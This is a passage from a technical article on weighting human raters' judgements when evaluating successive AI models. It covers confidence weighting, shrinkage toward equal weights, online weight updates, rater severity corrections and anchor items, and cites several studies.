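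Abramowitz and Mattei also derive gentle weights, but in a different way. They consider a judge who is sometimes wrong and who scores experts by how often they agree with the judge's answers. The judge's errors pull every expert's rate of agreement towards one half. In their example, five experts have accuracies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Log-odds weights based on these true accuracies let the best expert decide alone, so the panel is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% under equal weights. A judge who is right only 60% of the time produces much flatter weights, and the other four experts can overrule the best one if they all agree. With these weights the panel is right 89.8% of the time, almost as often as with weights based on the true accuracies.

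The flatter weights also provide some protection when the model changes. If the best expert and one of the 0.6 experts swap accuracies, the group is right 60% of the time with the true log-odds weights from the old model, 69% with the flatter ones and still 82% with equal weights. Flattening the weights would have lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on the old model and raised it by 9 on the new one.

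Medical data can be used to test how well following the best rater works when the evaluator has to find that rater first. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* re-analysed X-ray readings by 13 raters and MRI readings by 14, all of them chiropractors or radiologists. For every possible panel of three, it used 70% of the images to identify the best rater, then compared that rater with the panel's majority on the other 30%. It measured accuracy with Youden's index, which is the share of abnormal images read as abnormal plus the share of normal images read as normal, minus 1.

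The majority did better than the best rater when the raters' indices differed by less than 0.17 on average, and worse when they differed by more. If each rater is equally accurate on normal and abnormal images, a difference of 0.17 corresponds to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. In dissimilar panels, the best rater's advantage came from clearing normal images for X-rays and from catching abnormal ones for MRI scans. These comparisons are a favourable test of the record because both sets of images came from the same collection. The panels also overlapped heavily, so the threshold is based on few raters and could well differ elsewhere.

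### When two people beat the better one

When there are only two raters and they disagree, any unequal weights amount to following one of them, so fixed weights can't outperform the better rater. Pairs can outperform their better member when they talk to each other.

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, had pairs of people view two brief displays of striped patches, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained it. If they disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer, and then learned who was right. The researchers measured *sensitivity*, which is how reliably someone detects small differences in contrast.

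Their explanation is that people share how sure they are. Suppose each person's impression is the true difference plus random noise, and the confidence they express is the impression divided by the usual size of their own noise. If the pair adds up the two confidences and follows the sign of the total, its sensitivity is

$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The pair beats its better member only if the worse member's sensitivity is more than about 41% ($\sqrt2 - 1$) of the better member's. A pair with sensitivities of 1 and 0.8 reaches 1.27, but a pair with 1 and 0.2 reaches only 0.85, so the better member would do better alone.

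A pair could avoid this loss if its members communicated their impressions and their noise separately. Weighting the impressions by inverse variance would then give the pair a sensitivity of $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$, which is never below that of the better member. But Bahrami and colleagues explained in the 2012 paper that someone who hears "I'm fairly sure" cannot tell whether the speaker had a strong impression or usually perceives with little noise.

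The results fit the confidence formula. In the first experiment, the members of all 15 pairs had similar sensitivities, and the pairs significantly outperformed their better members. In the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one member's display, both displays or neither, at random from trial to trial. When only one member had noise, pairs did no better on average than the better member, and most pairs below the 0.4 ratio did worse. In *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency*, Hsieh, Fifić and Yang (2020) also found that pairs gained most when their members were similarly sensitive.

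The secret noise roughly simulates a change of model, since people's reliability changed without anyone telling them. The pairs did not adjust for it well enough to avoid losses. But the noise came and went between trials, whereas a new model's flaws persist, so a panel would have time to learn who is good at spotting them.

Two further experiments tested discussion and feedback separately. In the first, people saw only each other's choices and learned the correct answer after each trial, and pairs did no better than their better member. Pairs did beat their better member when they could talk, even though they never learned the correct answers. For these pairs, sharing confidence about the case at hand was more useful than learning each other's track records.

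### Confidence on each case

An evaluator can use raters' confidence without bringing them together. If a rater reports a probability $c$ of being right about a particular output, that probability can replace past accuracy in the log-odds formula, giving a weight of $\log(c/(1-c))$. The weights then change with each output and do not depend on the rater's record. A rater who struggles to judge a new model's outputs gets less weight, provided that they recognise the difficulty and report lower confidence.

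Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, compared this rule with real discussions. Three students each saw a different rapid sequence of 11 to 13 red and blue discs and judged whether a fair or a biased coin had produced it. They reported their confidence separately, then discussed the evidence and gave a joint answer.

| Method | Correct decisions |
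|---|---|
| Real discussion | 76.2% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 76.2% |
| Simple majority | 66.7% |

A decision counted as correct if it best fit all three sequences together. The 9.5-point gap is larger than one should expect elsewhere, because the researchers designed half the trials so that one strong piece of evidence outweighed two weak ones. The study was also small, with seven groups and 12 trials each.

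The task also suited confidence weighting because earlier research had shown that people judge their own confidence well in it, and because each student had separate evidence. Raters of AI outputs, by contrast, usually all read the same text. Meyen and colleagues give the similar example of radiologists whose opinions all depend on the quality of the same X-ray.

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) gave the contrast task to 38 people who worked alone, then grouped their answers afterwards. He first adjusted everyone's confidence ratings to the same average and spread, so that people who always report high confidence would not dominate. An evaluator can make this adjustment without knowing any correct answers. In pairs, the more confident member's answer was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. In groups of three, the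 most confident answer was right 71.9% of the time.

He then turned to comparisons of lines and shapes, which included many items that most people get wrong.

| Whose answer counts | Items most people got right | Items most people got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More confident member | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| Better member overall | 82.5% | 26.6% |

On the items that most people got wrong, the less confident member did best, at 31.9%. Koriat concludes that confidence tracks how many other people would give the same answer rather than whether the answer is true. For example, when two people are asked whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

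Reversing the rule wouldn't solve this, because an evaluator can't tell beforehand which items most people will get wrong. Following confidence still helps overall if most people get most of the items right, but it is least reliable for flaws that most raters overlook. A rater who has missed an error in a fluent argument has no particular reason to feel unsure, and may well report high confidence that the output is fine.

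### The tendency to weight people equally

Groups that know their members' abilities often fail to use that knowledge fully. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) studied pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China. People gave their own and their partner's opinions nearly equal weight, even with money at stake and explicit feedback about who was better. The better members gave their partner's opinion too much weight, and the worse members gave it too little.

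Meyen and colleagues found the same tendency, in a milder form, in their groups. They raised each log-odds weight to a power $\beta$, where 1 leaves the weights unchanged and 0 makes them equal. The best-fitting value for the real groups averaged 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 0.95. For raters with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, an exponent of 0.67 gives weights of 1.24, 0.89 and 0.55. B and C can now outvote A, so the panel follows the simple majority.

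Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, suggest that people may weight each other's judgements equally to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for difficult decisions. They also report that members of small groups tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which makes differences in ability harder to see.

Equal weighting is a mistake when the differences in raters' ability are large, known and lasting. In Mahmoodi and colleagues' study, pairs received feedback on one continuing task, and equal weighting impaired their decisions. When abilities may change, equal weighting can be sensible. If an evaluator considers every ranking of A, B and C equally likely on a new model, each has an expected accuracy of 0.7, and the simple majority is the best rule. The evaluator would have to be at least 94% sure that A is still the best, rather than the worst, to justify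 following A alone.

This argument applies to raters whose order is in doubt, not to those who guess. Adding two raters who flip coins to A, B and C lowers the accuracy of a simple majority from 79% to 72%. The drop is the same whichever of A, B and C is best, so the evaluator should still exclude known guessers.

### Discussion and feedback

Raters who vote separately never hear each other's reasons, which is a serious disadvantage when one of them notices something the others missed. Bang and Frith cite the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that only 10–20% of people solve alone but about 70% of groups solve. If three people each had a 15% chance of solving it independently, their majority vote would be right only 6% of the time. In a discussion, one person can show the others why an answer is right, which can't be achieved by weighting their votes by past records.

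A hidden reasoning error in an AI output may be similar, since it is often easier to recognise once someone has pointed to the faulty step. Bang and Frith report that people are generally swayed more by a well-argued opinion than by one merely stated with confidence. Discussion may help less with matters of taste or vague unease, which are harder to demonstrate.

Groups that discuss their judgements tend to focus on information everyone already has and neglect what only one member knows, so a rater who alone looked up a reference may never mention it. Discussion can also exaggerate the majority's initial leaning, and some people give up a correct opinion to fit in. Once raters have talked, their errors are no longer independent, so an evaluator can't treat their votes as separate evidence. Meyen and colleagues had their students record their answers before the discussion and cite earlier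 work in which this order improved group performance. Recording answers first also preserves the independent scores.

Feedback lets a group revise its view of who is good at what. Bang and Frith describe working groups that divide subjects among their members, consult the member responsible for each, and reassign a subject when that member's information proves unreliable. Raters who work alone and never learn the correct answers can't do this. The evaluator can do it for them, but only by finding out which of their verdicts on the new model were right.

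## Re-estimating weights for a new model

The most direct way to fix outdated weights is to test the raters again on the new model's outputs. The other methods need fewer expert judgements but rely on assumptions about what has changed.

### Fresh reference items

The evaluator draws a random sample of the new model's outputs, asks experts for the correct verdict on each, and compares the raters' verdicts with the experts'. The experts need better conditions than the raters, such as more time, access to the sources an answer cites, and tools for running code. Experts who work as quickly as the raters may miss the same flaws, and raters would then get credit for missing them.

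To tell a rater with accuracy $p_1$ from one with accuracy $p_2$, the evaluator needs about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

reference items per rater. The 1.96 keeps the chance of finding a difference where none exists at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For accuracies of 0.7 and 0.8, the formula gives about 290 items. If the two raters judge separate samples, the experts have to settle 580 items.

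Giving both raters the same items cuts the experts' work to 290 items. The number can fall further because raters often fail on the same difficult items, which then don't affect the difference between them. If the correlation between the two raters' successes is 0.4, about 175 shared items are enough. Specialists tend to fail on different items, which raises the number to about 350 if the correlation is −0.2.

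Identifying raters who are guessing takes far fewer items than ranking the others. About 36 items per rater are enough to tell an accuracy of 0.8 from a coin flip, so a small sample from the new model can show which raters to drop.

Rare flaws are a bigger obstacle. To tell detection rates of 0.7 and 0.8 apart, the evaluator needs 290 flawed outputs. If one output in 80 is flawed, the experts would have to read about 23,000 outputs to find them. They can save time by reading every output that any rater flagged and a random sample of the rest, then weighting each sampled output by the number of unflagged outputs it represents. Skipping the unflagged outputs would leave out the flaws that every rater missed.

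### What cheaper judgements can add

An evaluator with 290 expert verdicts on the new model's outputs can also estimate its quality directly. If 90% of the outputs are acceptable, the standard error of that estimate is 1.8 percentage points. The raters then help compare models only if they make the estimate more precise.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, calculated how much cheap judgements can add to expert ones. They were mainly interested in AI judges, but they note that their results also apply to crowd workers. Suppose experts judge $n$ outputs, and raters judge those and $N$ more. The method they analyse can be written as

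$$\hat q = \bar s_n + c\,(\bar z_N - \bar z_n)$$

Here $\bar s_n$ is the share of the $n$ outputs that the experts accept, and $\bar z_n$ and $\bar z_N$ are the shares of the two sets that the raters accept by their combined verdict. If the raters accept 90% of the outputs that the experts saw but 87% of the others, the experts probably saw a slightly easier sample, so the formula lowers the estimate. The factor $c$ is small when the raters' verdicts are only weakly related to the experts'.

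This method is useful to anyone who has only old weights. A mistake in the raters' combined verdict affects $\bar z_N$ and $\bar z_n$ equally on average, so it cancels out. Weights that don't suit the new model therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, provided the experts' sample is random and the evaluator fixed the weights beforehand. However, the method corrects only a model's average, not the verdicts on single outputs.

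If $\rho$ is the correlation between the raters' and the experts' verdicts, even an unlimited supply of rater verdicts can't make $n$ expert verdicts worth more than

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method using only these verdicts can do better. They also proved that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge's rate of agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy. Such a judge can at best halve the number of true labels needed.

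The saving in expert verdicts is often much smaller. Suppose 90% of a new model's outputs are acceptable, and a panel accepts 90% of the good outputs and rejects 40% of the flawed ones. The panel is right 85% of the time, but combining its verdicts with 300 expert verdicts gives an estimate only about as precise as 323 expert verdicts would give alone. With a panel that accepts 98% of the good outputs and rejects 80% of the flawed ones, the equivalent number is about 790. Better weights can help by raising the correlation between the panel's verdicts and the experts'.

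In experiments with now-outdated AI models, the best possible saving stayed below a factor of two in almost all cases, with the clear exception of strong judges assessing a much weaker model. Dorner and colleagues also note that their limit doesn't hold when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises to a factor of four.

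Relying on the judge without any expert verdicts can reverse the ranking of models. This happens when several models answer yes/no questions, each is right whenever the judge is right, and they are ranked by agreement with the judge. The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where a correct answer counts as a disagreement, so better models agree with the judge less often.

### Mixing old weights with equal ones

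Until fresh reference items arrive, the evaluator can rely on the old weights only in part. For $k$ raters, the mixture is

$$w_r = \lambda\, w_r^{\text{old}} + \frac{1-\lambda}{k}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the evaluator keeps the old weights, and with $\lambda = 0$ they use the simple average. Values in between pull the old weights towards equal weights, which statisticians call *shrinkage*.

Take the earlier example of three raters with independent errors and variances of 1, 1 and 4, whose best weights on the old model were 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights become 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22. If the raters' variances stay the same on the new model, the combined score has a variance of 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the old weights and 0.67 for equal ones. If the first and third raters swap variances, the combined score has a variance of 0.81, compared with 1.00 for the old weights and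 0.67 for equal ones. Relative to equal weights, the mixture keeps 75% of the old weights' gain in the first case and has 42% of their loss in the second.

The best $\lambda$ depends on how likely the swap is.

| Chance of a swap | Best $\lambda$ | Variance, old weights | Variance, mixture | Variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
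| 50% | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 67% or more | 0 | 0.81 or more | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Evaluators don't know this chance exactly, but they can lower $\lambda$ as the new model differs more from the old one. A crude measure of similarity is the overlap between the two models' mixes of flaws. In the earlier example, the old model's errors were 90% visible and 10% hidden, and the new model's were 20% visible and 80% hidden, so the overlap is 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.3. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.3 would reduce the harm done by the old weights, but the mean detection rate would still be 1.7 points lower than with equal weights, because mixing shrinks the differences between the raters' weights without reversing a wrong ranking.

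Trying a few values of the mixing parameter $\lambda$ on fresh reference items is better than re-estimating every rater's weight, because the evaluator has only one number to estimate and so needs fewer items. Frahm and Memmel's formula for mixing weights accounts only for how short the record is, so when the model changes, the evaluator has reason to move closer to equal weights than the formula suggests.

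### Discounting old records

Forecasters faced the same problem when the economy changed. In 1987, Francis Diebold and Peter Pauly proposed fitting the weights for combined forecasts with a regression in which recent errors count more than old ones. An evaluator can do something similar with raters' records. If rater $r$ judged $c_{rj}$ of $m_{rj}$ reference items correctly for the model $j$ generations back, the discounted accuracy is

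$$\hat p_r = \frac{\sum_j \delta^{\,j} c_{rj}}{\sum_j \delta^{\,j} m_{rj}}, \qquad 0 < \delta \le 1$$

For example, a rater might have been right on 90 of 100 items from the old model and 12 of 20 from the new one. Without a discount on the old items, the rater's estimated accuracy is 85%. With $\delta = 0.2$, the 100 old items count as 20, and the estimate falls to 75%. The new items alone give 60%, but 20 items are too few for a reliable estimate.

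Discounting can't help when a new model first arrives, because if every item in a rater's record comes from the old model, $\delta$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. It also weights items by age rather than relevance, although a new model's failures may resemble those of an older related model more than those of its immediate predecessor.

### Updating after every answer

Computer scientists have developed methods that revise the weights one answer at a time. In the *weighted-majority algorithm* of Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, every rater starts with the same weight, and the verdict with the most weight behind it wins. When the correct answer becomes known, the evaluator updates the weight of each rater who was wrong:

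$$w_r \leftarrow \beta\, w_r, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

With $\beta = 1/2$, the algorithm makes at most $2.41\,(m + \log_2 k)$ mistakes, where $m is the number made by the best of the $k$ raters. This bound holds for any sequence of answers, but it is a weak guarantee for a good panel. If the best of three raters is wrong on 30 of 300 outputs, the bound allows 76 mistakes. If all three are right 90% of the time and err independently, a simple majority vote would make about eight.

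The algorithm can also be slow to respond to a new model. Suppose rater C made ten more mistakes than rater A on the old model, so C's weight is 1/1024 of A's. If A now misses hidden flaws that C catches, A has to make 11 such mistakes before C has the greater weight.

Mark Herbster and Warmuth's *fixed-share algorithm* shortens this delay. After the usual update, which gives weights $w'_r$, each rater passes a fraction $\alpha$ of their weight to the others:

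$$w_r \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w'_r + \frac{\alpha}{k-1}\sum_{s \neq r} w'_s$$

If A and C are the only raters and $\alpha = 0.05$, C always keeps at least 5% of the total weight. C then overtakes A after A makes 4 mistakes instead of 11. But the evaluator also always gives some weight to raters who deserve none.

Both algorithms can learn from an output only if the correct answer is known and every rater has judged that output. Few evaluators routinely get correct answers, so in practice they would run the update only on reference items. *Online Mixture of Experts* also objects that many methods of this kind aim to match the best single expert, although a committee can do better. It shows that when experts err independently and have equal votes, the best committee always consists of the most accurate experts. An evaluator with ten raters therefore has to compare only ten possible panels, one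 of each size, instead of 1,023.

### Weights for kinds of flaws and outputs

If raters' detection rates for each failure type stay the same, the evaluator can keep those rates and update only the mix of flaws. In the example of visible and hidden errors, A, B and C then have overall rates of 0.43, 0.56 and 0.76 on the new model. A gets no weight because its rate is below one half. Subtracting one half from the other two rates and rescaling the results to sum to one gives B a weight of 0.19 and C a weight of 0.81. The weighted mean share of flaws flagged is 0.72, compared with 0.58 under equal weights. But C alone would decide every verdict, so the evaluator should first check how many false alarms C raises.

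This approach needs a separate record for each failure type, and the types that matter most for the new model may have been rare in the old one. Among 100 flawed outputs from the old model, only about ten would contain hidden errors. If C caught eight of ten, C's true detection rate could plausibly be from 49% to 94%. Records by type also provide no estimate for a type of flaw that the old model never produced, and they overstate detection rates if flaws of a familiar type have become harder to see.

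The evaluator can let raters' weights depend on features of an output that are known before anyone rates it, such as its length, its subject and whether it includes code. The type of flaw it contains isn't known until someone finds it. In *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019) trained one neural network to predict how reliable each annotator would be on each text and another to predict the correct label. Neither network needed reference answers.

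Crowd workers judged 800 pairs of sentences on whether the second followed from the first. The best version of the method inferred labels from these judgments with an F1 score of 93.0 (100 is perfect), compared with 92.6 for the Dawid–Skene model and 91.9 for a simple majority vote. An older method that also estimated reliability for each item scored 90.4, so estimating this extra detail can make the labels less accurate.

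The gain over majority vote was much larger with simulated annotators, most of whom were experts in a single category of question. The best version scored 99.0, and majority vote scored 78.8. But the Dawid–Skene model, which needs only one table per annotator, scored 98.3.

Forecasters have tried the same idea with longer records. *Bayesian forecast combination using time-varying features* (Li, Kang and Li, 2021) calculates each forecasting method's weight from recent features of the series. The combined forecasts did better than the paper's benchmarks on stock-market data and a large collection of other series. However, forecasters soon learn what actually happened, while people evaluating raters often don't learn the correct answer. A formula fitted to an old model's outputs may also give poor weights if the same features accompany different flaws in the new model's outputs.

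### Combining past records with a few new items

Companies that run crowdsourcing sites often have records of how their workers did on other tasks. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation*, combined such records with a few questions from a new task. If there is only one earlier task, and accuracies on the two tasks follow a joint normal distribution, the expected accuracy of a worker who scored $h$ on the earlier task is

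$$\mu_{\text{new}} + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}\,(h - \mu_{\text{old}})$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of workers' accuracies on each task, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the tasks.

In one of their datasets, people identified elephants in photographs and then petunias. Mean accuracy was 0.70 for elephants, with a standard deviation of 0.22, and 0.55 for petunias, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The researchers estimated a correlation of 0.65 between the two accuracies. Someone who scored 0.92 on elephants would have an expected accuracy of 0.66 on petunias. If they then got five of ten petunia questions right, a rough calculation that weights each piece of evidence by its precision would lower the estimate to about 0.60. In that calculation, the earlier record and the group average together have about the same weight as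 15 petunia questions.

The correlation determines how useful the old record is, and it varied widely. In the second dataset, the estimated correlation with the new task, recognising another flower, was 0.68 for one earlier task and 0.10 for another. These estimates come from 27 and 35 people. The researchers started the correlations at random values and adjusted them in 50 small steps, so the results may partly reflect the starting points.

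The full method also predicted how fast each person would learn. In the first dataset, the seven people it selected were right 79.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% for those a similar procedure selected using only the new questions. In the second dataset, the figures were 96.1% and 94.4%, but testing everyone equally and choosing the best gave 95.6%. In simulations, the advantage shrank as the number of new questions grew, because the old records added less information.

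Training helped far more than selection. After people answered ten questions and saw the correct answers, their average score rose from 55% to 79% in one group and from 65% to 85% in the other. Flowers are probably easier to learn than reasoning errors, but Sun and colleagues' results suggest that an evaluator with a few dozen reference items from a new model should consider using some to teach the raters and the rest to test them afterwards.

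### Overlap between raters

To tell whether a model has improved, an evaluator must also separate changes in the model from changes in the panel. Suppose rater A gives the old model an average score of 7.0. A and a new rater, B, then each score a random half of the new model's outputs, averaging 7.5 and 6.5. The overall average is still 7.0, but A's scores have risen by 0.5. Since both raters judged the same model, the one-point gap measures how much more harshly B scores than A. If A then leaves and B gives the next model 6.8, that equals 7.8 on A's scale.

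Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, applied this reasoning to an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, on nine aspects such as delays, interruptions and sound quality. One reviewer scored part of every batch. A second joined in May and took roughly half of each batch from then on. The researchers estimated

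$$y_{irt} = \theta_t + \gamma_r + \varepsilon_{irt}$$

where $y_{irt}$ is reviewer $r$'s score for interview $i$ in batch $t$, $\theta_t$ is the agent's reliability at the time, $\gamma_r$ is the reviewer's effect on the score (negative for a severe one), and $\varepsilon_{irt}$ is the remaining variation.

The second reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. This reviewer's arrival hid the agent's improvement in the raw scores, which had a trend of only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After the correction for severity, the trend was 0.102 a month, and estimated reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period.

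This method works only if reviewers get comparable interviews within each batch and their severity stays constant. The gap between the two reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more variation than chance would explain, but the second reviewer was more severe in all nine shared batches. The first reviewer's scores alone gave a slightly steeper trend, 0.124 a month, which supports the correction. But if both reviewers had become more lenient together, the result would have looked like an improvement in the agent.

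The mix of applicants also changed during the study, which could account for part of the rise. Support tickets give some independent evidence. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems.

A single severity correction per reviewer would have left large errors on individual aspects and could have led engineers to fix the wrong one. The second reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations more severe on delays but only 0.13 more severe on conversation structure, and flagged critical failures less often.

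The evaluated model can also change without a new name. The agent's largest jump came between two batches in late May, when the company recorded no new release. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without evaluation, uncertainty about the agent would be as large as the biggest change they saw around a release. The estimate is rough, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks, but it suggests raters' records can also go out of date between official releases.

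Overlap doesn't require two people to score every output. Riley and colleagues recommend one rating per output when the budget is fixed, because a second rating would halve the number of inputs in the study. They also recommend giving raters equal shares of the work. An evaluator can follow this advice and still compare raters' severity by splitting each model's outputs among them at random. If two people scored a small fraction of the outputs, the evaluator would also see where they disagree.

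Severity corrections can't show which rater is right, though. Both interview reviewers' scores imply the same improvement, so an evaluator needs reference answers to learn which reviewer judges better.

### Repeated anchors

To find out whether a rater has changed, the evaluator can periodically have the rater score the same set of old outputs, called *anchors*, which already have human scores. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) used anchors to check AI judges that monitor a product, since the company behind a judge may update it without notice. When the product's scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores for them move away from the human scores, the judge must have changed.

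In Li's main set-up, the current judge re-scored one of 200 anchors for every five items in the stream. The monitoring method treats each re-scored anchor as a small bet that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets gain nothing on average, so the total stake rarely grows large. An alarm goes off when the stake passes a threshold, which Li set to keep the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm to at most 10%. A separate method monitors the product's scores. If both alarms go off, the verdict is that the judge changed, unless the anchor alarm comes more than a set number of items after the product alarm.

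Li tested the method on chatbot answers and summaries, with 60 simulated streams for each condition. When a stricter prompt made the judge harsher, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 streams of chatbot answers and in all 120 streams of summaries, with 300 items allowed between the alarms. In half of these streams, the product had also become worse. The method identifies only the judge in such cases because a changed judge can't reliably assess the product.

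The method needed frequent anchors to detect changes reliably. When Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model, the main set-up detected the change in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 7% of streams. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every anchor, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed. An evaluator who tests human raters every week in the same way will eventually flag a rater who hasn't changed.

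People are harder to monitor than AI judges because they may remember an anchor item and repeat their earlier score. Their scores also vary more from one occasion to the next. When scientists rated the same research idea twice on a ten-point scale, their two scores differed by about 2.2 points. With that much variation, an evaluator needs about 150 repeat ratings from one rater to detect a lasting shift of half a point. For most panels, looking for a shift that all the raters share is more realistic.

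Old anchors also can't show whether a rater misses new kinds of flaws. Rater A, who catches 95% of visible errors and 30% of hidden ones, will score the old model's outputs just as before, so the anchors won't show a problem. Suppose 10% of each model's outputs are flawed, but the old model's flaws are mostly visible and the new model's are mostly hidden. A would flag 8.9% of the old model's outputs and only 4.3% of the new model's. The new model would seem to have about half as many flaws, and A's steady anchor scores would make the improvement look real.

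The evaluator should therefore keep some of the old anchors to check whether raters have changed, and add expert-judged outputs from each new model to check whether raters can judge it. Li also recommends having people rescore the anchors from time to time, because standards of quality can change.

A fixed list of faults can hide problems in the same way. While the interview company was testing changes to its agent before release, the reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but the scores for the nine aspects barely moved. The checklist didn't cover whatever had gone wrong, and the problem showed up in the ratings only because the form also asked for a general impression.

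### Checking whether the weights matter

Before spending money on any of these remedies, an evaluator can calculate both the weighted and the simple average and see whether they rank the models differently. The same raters should have scored both models, or the evaluator should first correct for severity. Let $\Delta_r$ be rater $r$'s average score for the new model minus their average for the old one. The difference between the models is then

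$$\sum_r w_r \Delta_r$$

If every rater prefers the same model, no set of positive weights can change the ranking. Otherwise, the ranking may depend on the weights. For example, if rater A scores the new model 0.6 points higher than the old one, rater B scores it 0.1 higher, and rater C scores it 0.4 lower, the old model ranks first if C has enough weight.

| Weights | A | B | C | New model's lead |
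|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | +0.10 |
| Old | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | +0.27 |
| Based on the new mix of flaws | 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 | −0.31 |

The new model scores higher under the old weights and under equal weights, but the old model scores higher under the third set. If A and B share the remaining weight equally, the old model leads when C has more than 47% of the total. Experts should judge whether C deserves that much weight, starting with the outputs on which A and C disagree most.

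The evaluator should also check how much the ranking depends on which outputs were sampled. They can draw 1,000 new samples of the same size from the inputs, allowing repeats within each, and recalculate both averages every time. If the new model leads under equal weights in only 600 of these samples, the evaluator needs more outputs before worrying about the weights.
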